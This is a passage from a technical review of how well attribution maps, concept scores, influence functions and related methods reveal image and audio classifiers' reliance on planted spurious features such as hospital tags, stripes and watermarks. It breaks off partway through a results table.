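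A network counted as a decoy model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the decoys. A clean model had to score below 0.1 for every combination of the three decoys and the classes, 15 scores in all for the hand X-rays. Because the thresholds are far apart, the two groups' maps should be easier to distinguish than in experiments that compare models with smaller differences in reliance.

A model that is clean in this sense may still change its answer on almost a tenth of the images when someone adds a tag. It may also rely on a decoy that was already in the data. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that they can rule out only the three they planted.

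The score detects networks like Model C, which accepts either the intended feature or the decoy. In the two-feature example, Model A scores 0, while Models B and C both score 1. So, as with the dogs on bamboo, a high score doesn't show that the network ignores the intended feature. A map that highlights both the bones and the tag may be correct.

### Comparing maps from the two kinds of model

The paper's three measures, and a variant of one of them, each compare two maps. The ideal map in the table has all the attribution on the decoy.

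| Measure | Map | Compared with | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Decoy model, marked input | The ideal map | High |
| Cause for concern | Decoy model, unmarked input | Clean model, unmarked input | Low |
| False alarm | Decoy model, marked input | Clean model, marked input | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Clean model, marked input | The ideal map | Low |

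Known-signal detection represents an auditor who suspects the tag and looks at X-rays that have it. Cause for concern represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and has only X-rays without it. If the two models' maps are nearly identical on those X-rays, the auditor could not detect the problem from the maps. The false-alarm measures test whether a clean model's maps would make an auditor wrongly suspect that it uses the tag.

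All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM), the visual similarity measure that also appeared in the experiment with dogs on bamboo. SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For a window with mean values ā and b̄ in the two maps, variances σₐ² and σ_b², and covariance σₐb,

SSIM = [ (2āb̄ + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) ] / [ (ā² + b̄² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂) ].

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and natural images below 0.005.

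The formula gives a window a score of 1 where both maps are blank, so two sparse maps can have a high average even if they highlight different regions. The same happens if all the values are tiny compared with the formula's constants.

### Results for the hospital tag

The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For hand X-rays with the tag, the average similarities were as follows.

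| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The decoy models' maps were moderately or highly similar to the ideal map, so the methods do highlight the tag when it is in the image. Adebayo and colleagues found similar results for the stripes.

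But the clean models' maps also resembled the ideal map, even though these models had passed the test for ignoring the tag. The top and bottom rows both compare maps of marked images with the same ideal, so the difference between them shows how well a method separates the two kinds of model. The table below gives this difference for the tag in all three collections.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
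|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knees | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For dogs, the clean models' gradient maps were slightly more similar to the ideal map than the decoy models' maps were. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The results for hand X-rays are more favourable, but the auditor would still have to judge from one model's maps whether the tag stood out more than it would for a clean model. Some of the similarity may come from regions that are blank in both maps, so the clean models' maps did not necessarily have a bright spot on the tag.

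The results in the false-alarm row support the same conclusion. In 11 of the 12 combinations of method and collection, the two models' maps were more alike on tagged images than on untagged ones, even though only the decoy model changes its answer because of the tag. The methods probably assign attribution to a conspicuous tag in both models.

Guided Backpropagation scored highest on all four measures. It was the best method for confirming a known tag but the worst for directly distinguishing the two models' maps. This is consistent with its results on the pasted dogs and the chest X-rays.

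### What the cause-for-concern values show

Adebayo and colleagues take the cause-for-concern values as evidence that the methods do not reveal the tag to someone who doesn't know about it, but on their own scale most of the values do not seem to support this. Across the three collections, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or slightly more. Only Guided Backpropagation had high or fairly high values, from 0.64 to 0.75, and the paper defines a high value as the bad result. With the other methods, the maps of the two models differed considerably even on images without the tag.

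The decoy may not have caused that difference, because two networks that start from different random weights can produce different maps even if they learn from the same images. The obvious baseline is the similarity between the maps of two clean models. The researchers could have calculated it, since they trained five models of each kind from different starting weights, but the paper does not report it. If two clean models also score about 0.37, the tag has made no detectable difference to the maps of untagged X-rays, whereas a score of 0.9 would mean it has made a large difference.

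The general SSIM scale cannot replace this baseline. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues made gradient maps of clothing pictures for a network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.70, although the correlation between the two networks' pixel rankings was only 0.001. These maps were more similar by SSIM than those of the clean and decoy hand models, which had learned the same task from almost the same data.

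A later test raises further doubts about the measures. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations often hold information about decoys that people cannot see. Its authors applied the three measures to artificial maps for images of simple shapes, with a stripe as the decoy. One set of maps was designed to be perfect, so on marked images it highlighted only the stripe for the decoy model and only the shape for the clean model. Another set was pure noise.

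| Measure | Perfect maps | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Cause for concern | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| False alarm | 0.990 | 0.996 |

The measures barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The perfect method should have had a low false-alarm value, because its maps for the two models highlighted different things. Cardozo and colleagues argue that the measures need a separate baseline for each type of explanation. The high scores for noise also conflict with the near-zero scores in the hand X-ray study. The two teams may have scaled their maps differently, which would change the influence of the constants in the formula. The artificial result therefore shows that an SSIM value means little without a baseline from the same images and software, but not that the values for real X-rays are wrong.

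Even if the decoy changed the maps of untagged X-rays, the change might not help the auditor. An auditor who receives one trained network has no clean version to compare it with. If they had one, they would see, for example, slightly more attribution on the wrist and slightly less on the fingers, but nothing that indicates a tag. In the two-feature example, too, Integrated Gradients explains Models A and B differently on an unmarked positive, but neither explanation reveals the decoy. A low cause-for-concern value therefore doesn't show that a method finds the decoy, although a high value would show that the method misses it on unmarked images.

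"Unknown" can mean that the auditor has never heard of the decoy or that the audit set does not contain it. The cause-for-concern measure assumes both. But if every pre-puberty X-ray from a hospital has the tag, an auditor who tests the network on other X-rays from that hospital will see the tag whenever they look at that class. Similarly, nobody had noticed the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but it was in the images, so the maps could highlight it. The measure fits an auditor who uses X-rays from another hospital, or who looks only at the other age groups.

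### The blurred background

All four methods did badly on the blur, even on images that had it. Their known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 for hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. On hands, Guided Backpropagation was the best method for the tag but the worst for the blur. An auditor who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from these maps.

The size of the background probably doesn't explain the failure, since most methods in the 2020 study scored much higher when the ideal map covered a whole background. Blurring may be the cause instead, as it was for SHAP on the bird photographs.

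The figures are in some doubt, however. An appendix to the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur on hands, several times higher than those in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The appendix does not define its measure, but the abbreviation suggests the same comparison with the ideal map, and its figures for the tag are close to those in the main results.

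The blur also shows that a low cause-for-concern value does not mean an auditor would notice a problem. For hands, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had values between 0.24 and 0.29 for the blur, lower than for the tag. If low values meant an auditor would notice, these methods would expose the blur better than the tag, and would do so on images without the blur even though they failed to show it on images that had it.

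### Concepts and influential training images

The researchers also tested TCAV. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist helped them define six clinical concepts, all parts of the hand and forearm that doctors examine to estimate bone age. They also added the decoys as concepts. They compared the scores from different models using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are likely to come from the same distribution.

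When the researchers included the decoy as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the maps did, since its scores for clean models did not suggest reliance on the decoys. But when the researchers compared only the clinical concepts, the scores of decoy models and clean ones did not differ significantly. An auditor who tested only the finger joints and the wrist would therefore have had no reason to suspect a tag.

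Automatic Concept Explanations (ACE) could remove the need to name the decoy. It cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, which TCAV then scores. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE cannot score the tag as a separate concept if the tag is always part of a larger segment.

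Influence functions take another approach, which is to find the training images that most affected an answer. For a test image t and a training image i, the estimated influence is

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula approximates how the loss on t would change if image i counted slightly more in training. Because such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers trained linear models to imitate the networks and calculated the influences on those.

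When the test image was marked, the training images that most influenced the decoy models' predictions included more marked ones. This held for all three decoys, even the blur. An auditor would still have to use a marked test image and notice what the influential training images had in common, which is easier for a tag than for a blurred background.

A common quality check for influence rankings measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a higher share is better. The check was misleading here, because the share rose for the decoy models. This probably happened because a class-wide decoy appears in only one class, so a network that groups images by the tag also groups them by class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check can create false confidence in a decoy model.

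### What people noticed, told and not told

The researchers also recruited 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, because measures of similarity between maps can't show what a person would conclude from them. They told only a randomly chosen group about possible decoys. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions, then rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports a statistically significant result.

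| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Decoy model, not told | Decoy model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned about possible decoys and saw TCAV scores rejected the decoy model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, and that SmoothGrad and influence rankings failed even for those who had.

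Among people who received no warning, each type of explanation lowered the median rating of the decoy model from 4 to 3. For influence rankings, this seems to reflect general doubt, because the clean model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean model got a 4, so people trusted the decoy model somewhat less but did not reject it. An auditor who is unsure might investigate further or approve the model anyway.

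TCAV's advantage among those who were told about possible decoys is also less clear than the rejection suggests. Their median rating was 3 for the clean model and 2 for the decoy model. The difference was also one point for TCAV without the warning, and for SmoothGrad in both groups. The warning may have made TCAV's users stricter with every model rather than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so one point may not mean much. People who were warned but saw no explanations rated the decoy model one point higher than the clean one.

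Such tools are intended for practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Specialists might have done better, although the study does not show this. The paper also doesn't specify whether the photographs shown to participants contained the decoy. If they did not, SmoothGrad had no decoy to highlight, and the low success rate would be weak evidence about whether people can interpret a map that shows one.

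In the smaller 2020 study, where each breed had its own background, SmoothGrad users gave the decoy model a median rating of 2, compared with 3 here. People are probably more likely to suspect a problem when maps highlight a canyon instead of a beagle than when one breed's maps have a small extra highlight. Participants in both studies also knew what dogs look like. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2020 that results might differ if participants had no expertise in the task, such as reading X-rays.

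Telling people what to look for had a similar effect in research on fairness. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares models that use a protected characteristic directly with models that use a proxy, a feature that correlates with it. Explanations alone helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect bias. People noticed the indirect bias when the researchers disclosed it, especially if they also had explanations. A proxy resembles an unfamiliar decoy because people can see that the model uses it without realising that it is a problem. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the model's biases, whether or not they had noticed them.

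### Using the methods in an audit

Adebayo and colleagues offer practical advice for confirming a visible decoy.

- For attribution maps, use inputs that contain the suspected decoy, and compute the map for the class that the decoy predicts.
- For TCAV, define the decoy as a concept in advance and test it against that class.
- For influence rankings, start from a test input that contains the decoy.

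They argue that an auditor must therefore know which decoys to test for. This is clearly true of TCAV, which cannot score a concept that nobody has defined. Attribution maps need only the right image and the right class. With a class-wide decoy, an auditor who suspects nothing can meet both conditions by checking every class with images from the same source as the training data. The auditor then has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant and establish that the model uses it. The small differences between clean and decoy models in the tag experiment suggest that the map alone is not enough to establish that use, and that the auditor should remove the tag and run the model again.

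The advice also rests on a study that did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, although Grad-CAM had done well on the pasted dogs and SHAP later did well on chest X-rays with a tag. The study covered only images, and it trained all its clean models on data without the planted decoy. An auditor may not have such data.

The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) proposes having an expert label a small audit set and mark the features that matter in each image, rather than search attribution maps for something suspicious. An algorithm then adjusts the network until it matches both the labels and the marked features. The thesis reports that this can remove a model's reliance on a decoy. For hand X-rays, the expert could mark the bones that indicate age without first guessing that the problem was a hospital tag.

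## Telling decoy models from clean models by their explanations

In the dog-breed study, people who had not been warned about decoys did not reject the decoy model, whichever explanation they saw. Either the explanations lacked the necessary information or people could not see it. One way to find out is to train a classifier on many explanations. If it can tell whether a new explanation came from a decoy model or a clean one, the explanations contain the information.

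For simple images, a classifier can often tell decoy models from clean models by their explanations. But it must be trained on explanations already labelled as coming from decoy or clean models, and an auditor with a single suspect model has none. Other methods compare the suspect model with clean reference models, which are hard to obtain when every example of the class contains the decoy, because any model trained on the available data may learn it.

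### The Explainer Divergence Score

The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the alternative that Cardozo and colleagues proposed to the similarity measures they had criticised. It takes five steps.

1. Choose a decoy and train 100 decoy models and 100 clean ones, each from different starting weights.
2. Set aside 30 models of each kind.
3. Take images that the models did not train on. For each image, pick one of the remaining 140 models at random, explain its prediction and label the explanation "decoy" or "clean".
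4. Train a classifier to predict this label from the explanation alone.
5. Test the classifier on explanations of further images by the 60 models set aside. Its accuracy is the EDS.

Using so many models removes a weakness of the hand X-ray comparison, where different starting weights could have caused the differences between the maps. Differences caused by starting weights cannot help the classifier label models it has never seen, so it must rely on something that decoy models have in common.

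Statisticians use the same idea to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, a classifier trained to tell the samples apart should have near-chance accuracy on new data, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains.

The score also has a basis in information theory. Before anyone sees an explanation, the two kinds of model are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, is the average amount by which one explanation reduces that uncertainty. It is 0 if decoy and clean models produce the same mix of explanations, and 1 if no explanation could come from both. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, with its loss measured in bits,

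average loss = 1 − D + (a penalty for imperfect probabilities).

Suppose half of the decoy models' maps have a bright corner, the clean models' maps never do, and the maps are otherwise alike. A quarter of all maps then have a bright corner, and those must come from decoy models. For a map without one, the chance that it came from a decoy model is ⅓, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so D is 0.31. The best classifier labels a map "decoy" only if it has a bright corner, and is right 75% of the time.

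In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough for the penalty to be negligible, and a few confident mistakes can make the loss very large. Cardozo and colleagues therefore report accuracy instead. An EDS of 0.5 is chance accuracy, so the classifier has learned nothing from the explanations about which kind of model produced them, though a better classifier might. A score clearly above 0.5 shows that the explanations contain this information.

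The EDS distinguished maps of pure noise from perfect ones, which the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues barely did. Noise maps scored 0.512, and artificial maps designed to be perfect scored 0.823. The perfect maps were the same for both kinds of model on unmarked images of the classes without the decoy, which made up a quarter of the images. An ideal classifier would have guessed on those and been right on the rest, scoring 0.875, so the EDS somewhat understated the information in the perfect maps.

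### What the classifier could tell

In the main experiment, the models classified flat shapes from the dSprites dataset. One class had a decoy, which was either a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. Cardozo and colleagues made the attribution maps with Integrated Gradients. They also tested lists of influential training examples and concept extraction, which uses a network's activations to identify the named concepts it has detected. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for each kind of image.

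| Explanation and decoy | All images | Decoy class, marked | Decoy class, unmarked | Other classes, marked | Other classes, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map, square | 0.799 | 0.902 | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.590 |
| Attribution map, stripe | 0.831 | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Attribution map, noise | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.682 | 0.610 |
| Influential examples, square | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.860 |
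| Influential examples, stripe | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.829 |
| Influential examples, noise | 0.795 | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.707 |
| Concepts, square | 0.715 | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.578 |
| Concepts, stripe | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.618 | 0.815 | 0.596 |
| Concepts, noise | 0.744 | 0.863 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.652 |

The classifier correctly identified a model as decoy or clean 84 to 90% of the time from a single attribution map of an unmarked decoy-class image, even though the image contained no decoy to highlight. Maps of unmarked images from the other classes were much less informative.

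The pattern did not hold for 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solid objects. The maps gave an EDS between 0.987 and 1.00, and at least 0.984 for unmarked images of the other classes. The EDS for influential examples fell to between 0.675 and 0.867, so the ranking of the methods depends on the data. Cardozo and colleagues note that the maps of these unmarked images show no obvious sign that a person could use to tell the models apart. The classifier may be recognising only a side effect of training on marked data, such as the model having learned the shapes less well, and an auditor could not identify the decoy from that.

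The classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the decoy it was tested on, although the paper's title calls the decoys "unknown". A more realistic test would be to train it on models that use the square and test it on models that use the stripe. If that worked, an auditor could plant decoys to produce labelled decoy models. They would still need clean models, which they may not be able to train on data that already has a class-wide decoy. Hospital X-rays are also far more varied than hearts and ovals, so the classifier might need many more training models.

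### Whether a suspect stands out from normal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, dispensed with the labelled decoy models. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet, identical except for their random starting points, and asked whether the maps of an abnormal network differ from theirs. For one image,

anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps).

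They measured distance with LPIPS, which compares how a trained image network responds to two pictures and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. A score near 1 means the suspect differs from normal networks about as much as they differ from one another. The hand X-ray comparison lacked this baseline. A method detects a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images is higher than that of every normal network.

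The 24 abnormal networks were of seven types. Three types had clearly lower accuracy on ordinary images, for example because they had trained on very noisy pictures, and the methods detected nearly all of these. The other four types behaved strangely only on certain inputs:

- Decoy networks had trained on images with the number of the class written in the bottom right corner. The number was on 10, 30, 50 or 100% of the images.
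- Backdoored networks gave a fixed answer whenever a trigger pattern appeared.
- Some networks had trained without any images of one class.
- One network had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

The table shows how many of these each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Caricatures are generated pictures that exaggerate what a layer responds to in an image; they are not attribution maps.

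| Method | Decoy (of 4) | Backdoor (of 6) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients detected every decoy network, even when Denain and Steinhardt used other image networks to compute the distance. Since the 50 images had no numbers on them, this agrees with the EDS result that maps of unmarked images can reveal a decoy model. But the same method missed five of the six backdoors, so detecting one kind of fault doesn't mean it will detect another.

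In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the anomaly score could identify the inputs that carry the decoy. They compared 40 images that had the class number with 40 that didn't, and calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that an image with the number has a higher anomaly score than one without it. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance.

| Training images with the number | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
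|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Integrated Gradients failed only at 100%, where the number was a class-wide decoy. With the two other versions of the distance, its AUC there was even lower, at 0.33 and 0.35, so the unmarked images stood out more than the marked ones. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. A plausible explanation is that the unmarked images, which the test treats as normal, are unusual for a network trained with the number on every image. Such a network loses much of its accuracy when the number is missing. An auditor who followed the highest anomaly scores would end up looking at images without the decoy.

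Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so they say that failing is strong evidence against a method but passing is little evidence for it. Normal networks usually differ in design and training as well as in their initial weights, which would make an abnormal one harder to spot.

The auditor's problem is worse when the decoy appears in every example of a class. If every available X-ray of a disease has a hospital tag, the reference networks will probably learn the tag too, and the suspect network will look normal beside them. Training the reference networks on X-rays from elsewhere avoids this, but the suspect network may then look different for harmless reasons, such as a different type of scanner.

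### Adding a model that predicts the suspected decoy

An auditor who suspects a particular decoy can make the comparison more specific. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which uses the attribution maps of three models. The first is the suspect model. The second, the baseline, was trained on the same task with balanced data, in which the suspected decoy does not predict the label. The third, the attribute predictor, was trained on the same balanced data to recognise the decoy.

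In one experiment, the suspect detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the suspected decoy was gender. Its training data had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women, so nearly everyone in each class had the same gender. If the suspect relies on gender, its maps should resemble the gender predictor's more than the baseline's do.

OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks them by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one list of ranks per model. It then measures the partial correlation between the suspect's list and the attribute predictor's, which is how far they agree once their resemblance to the baseline is taken out. If S is the suspect, A the attribute predictor and B the baseline, and r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, then

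partial correlation = (r_SA − r_SB r_AB) / √[(1 − r_SB²)(1 − r_AB²)].

The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 for the face photographs, for chest X-rays where a patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs, and for brain scans where sex predicted Alzheimer's disease. As Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training data, up to 2,000 per group for the photographs and X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. The correlation therefore followed how much the networks relied on the spurious feature, which the team measured by each network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately.

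OSCAR also shows which regions produce the correlation. For faces, these included the lower part of the face, where a network can detect gender but not hair colour. When the researchers weakened one network's response to such regions and strengthened its response to the regions it shared with the baseline, its accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. When they shuffled the weights used for this correction, accuracy stayed at 21% on average, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. On chest X-rays, where signs of sex are more spread out, the same correction raised one network's accuracy on the worst group by about four points and slightly lowered another's.

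Averaging over all images can hide a decoy that appears in different places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compare the three models image by image and sort the results into recurring patterns. In one test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they covered the eighth of the image that the method linked most closely to the background. This changed one network's accuracy by about one percentage point, while covering an equal area linked to the bird cut it by 26.5 points. The small effect of covering the background is hard to interpret because most of the background was still visible. Achara and colleagues also warn that a region can score highly because the suspect and the attribute predictor both give it *less* attribution than the baseline would suggest, so a highlight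 does not prove that the suspect uses the region.

Both versions need labels for the suspected decoy and enough exceptions to build a balanced training set. For faces and chest X-rays, OSCAR used 2,500 images of each combination, except for blond men, who had only 1,374. Images should also be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the face or body. Achara and colleagues do not assume that the baseline is entirely free of the decoy.

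A class-wide decoy has no exceptions in the data. If every blond person in the data were a woman and everyone else a man, "blond" and "woman" would be the same label. The suspect, the baseline and the gender predictor would then be the same model trained three times, and removing the baseline would leave only random variation. An auditor could take exceptions from another source, but could then also measure accuracy on them directly. OSCAR would add the location of the decoy.

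### Putting names to the sounds a classifier uses

None of these comparisons gives the auditor a verbal description of the decoy. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) try to provide one for audio classifiers in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, using a method that needs no reference model to run. They paired each of five target sounds with a sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one network on target clips that all contained the accompanying sound and another on target clips without it. Both networks used the same clips for the other four classes, and none of those clips contained the accompanying sound, so it was a class-wide decoy for the first network.

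The explanation method is a form of occlusion. It cuts a clip into pieces a tenth of a second long, silences random subsets of them and fits a simpler model that predicts the classifier's output from which pieces remain. Bolaños and colleagues kept the most important tenth of each clip and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model then condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts that set the class apart from the others. They counted a concept if at least three of the six models had produced it.

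The researchers checked whether the networks had learned the decoys by testing each network on target clips with and without the second sound. The table gives the average of each network's accuracy on the target clips and its accuracy on all other clips, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Target and decoy | With the decoy | Without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
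| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the five networks did significantly worse without the decoy. The clips with and without the decoy were different recordings, so this was not a paired-input test. The bird clips without wind seem to have been harder anyway, since the network trained without wind also scored 0.08 lower on them. That could account for almost half of the drop for birds. The liquid clips with and without speech were equally hard for the clean network, so the much larger drop there almost certainly reflects reliance on speech.

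The method identified three of the four decoys that the networks had learned. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which would at least give an auditor a reason to listen to the clips.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but the evidence is thin. They seem to have explained the clean networks on clips without the decoy, which contained no laughter to detect. The dog network is a better test because every dog clip it was trained on contained a clock, but it did not depend on the clock. No clock appeared among its concepts. This is only one case, though, and audio models that could not name wind may also have missed a ticking clock. The clean applause network also produced the concept "crowd noise". The researchers treat this as a possible shortcut they had not planted, but they would need to test the network on applause without a crowd to rule out a false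 alarm.

In this study, the clean networks served only to evaluate the method. To use it, an auditor needs the suspect classifier and clips from the same source as its training data, which will contain any class-wide decoy. Such decoys also fit the instruction to keep only concepts that set a class apart, since they occur in no other class. The auditor then has to recognise that laughter is not applause and collect some applause without laughter to confirm the fault. This takes far fewer recordings than training a clean classifier.

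## Watermarked cats and dogs: highlights on a feature the model does not use

In the hand X-ray study, the maps of clean models resembled those of decoy models, but the similarity scores were hard to interpret. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for false alarms with a simpler measure, the amount of attribution that falls on a watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and found that the watermark received almost as much attribution in networks that did not use it as in networks that relied on it.

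They conclude that attribution depends mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, and very little on what the model has learned. Their evidence is strong that, for the methods they tested, a highlighted watermark is a poor sign that the model uses it. Their evidence is weaker that the maps contain almost no information about what the model relies on.

### Training with and without a useful watermark

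The data were 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text near the top of the picture, covering 12% of the pixels. Clark and colleagues made three versions of the data and trained 25 networks on each, varying the starting weights and the split between training and test images.

- The decoy networks trained on data with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
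- The balanced networks trained on data with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- The no-watermark networks trained on the original photographs.

The table gives the average AUC of each group on new photographs (how often a network ranks a random dog above a random cat).

| Networks | Tested with 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
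|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No-watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The decoy networks used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. But they also used the animals, because a network that used only the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 in the first column and 0.50 in the second. In the first column, it would rank the dog higher in the 64% of pairs where only the dog has a watermark, and in about half of the 32% where both animals or neither have one.

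The balanced networks had almost the same AUC in every test, so they are the best clean models in the study. The watermark affected the no-watermark networks, although they were trained without it. Their AUC was 0.90 on unmarked photographs, 0.87 when half were marked and 0.85 when most of the marks were on dogs. The watermark may have pushed their answers slightly towards "cat".

### What each explanation predicts

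Clark and colleagues applied every network to each test photograph twice, with and without the watermark, and measured the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW). If aᵢ is the absolute attribution of pixel i, W is the set of watermark pixels, and the image has D pixels, then

RIW = [ (1/|W|) Σ_{i in W} aᵢ ] / [ (1/D) Σ_{all i} aᵢ ].

An RIW of 1 means that the area receives the same attribution per pixel as the rest of the image. An RIW of 2 means that it receives twice the image's average per pixel, or about 24% of the total attribution for this watermark. For unmarked photographs, the calculation uses the pixels that the watermark would have covered.

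They gave four possible reasons for a high RIW, each with a different prediction, and a fifth possibility that the cause was something else or a mixture.

| Reason for the attribution | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the watermark predicts the label | Much higher for decoy networks than for the others, with or without the watermark in the picture |
| Suppression: the network uses the watermark to cancel noise | Much higher for balanced networks than for no-watermark networks |
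| Novelty: the network has never seen a watermark | High only for no-watermark networks on marked photographs |
| Salience: the watermark is conspicuous | High on marked photographs and low on unmarked ones, for all networks |

The prediction for informativeness is too strict in one respect. Clark and colleagues expected a decoy network's maps to highlight the watermark's area even when the watermark is missing, because its absence is evidence for "cat". But the bird and zebra experiments showed that attribution maps are poor at showing that something is missing, so even a good method might highlight the area only when the watermark is there. The way to distinguish the explanations is to check whether decoy networks have a higher RIW than clean networks on the same marked photographs.

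### Similar highlights for every network

The five methods were the deconvolutional network, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that averages gradients), LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-ε is the variant of LRP with the small constant in the denominator, and LRP-αβ is the variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The table gives the average RIW for photographs of dogs. The values for marked cats were slightly higher. The last two rows are baselines that do not use a network.

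| Method | Decoy, marked | Balanced, marked | No-watermark, marked | All networks, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
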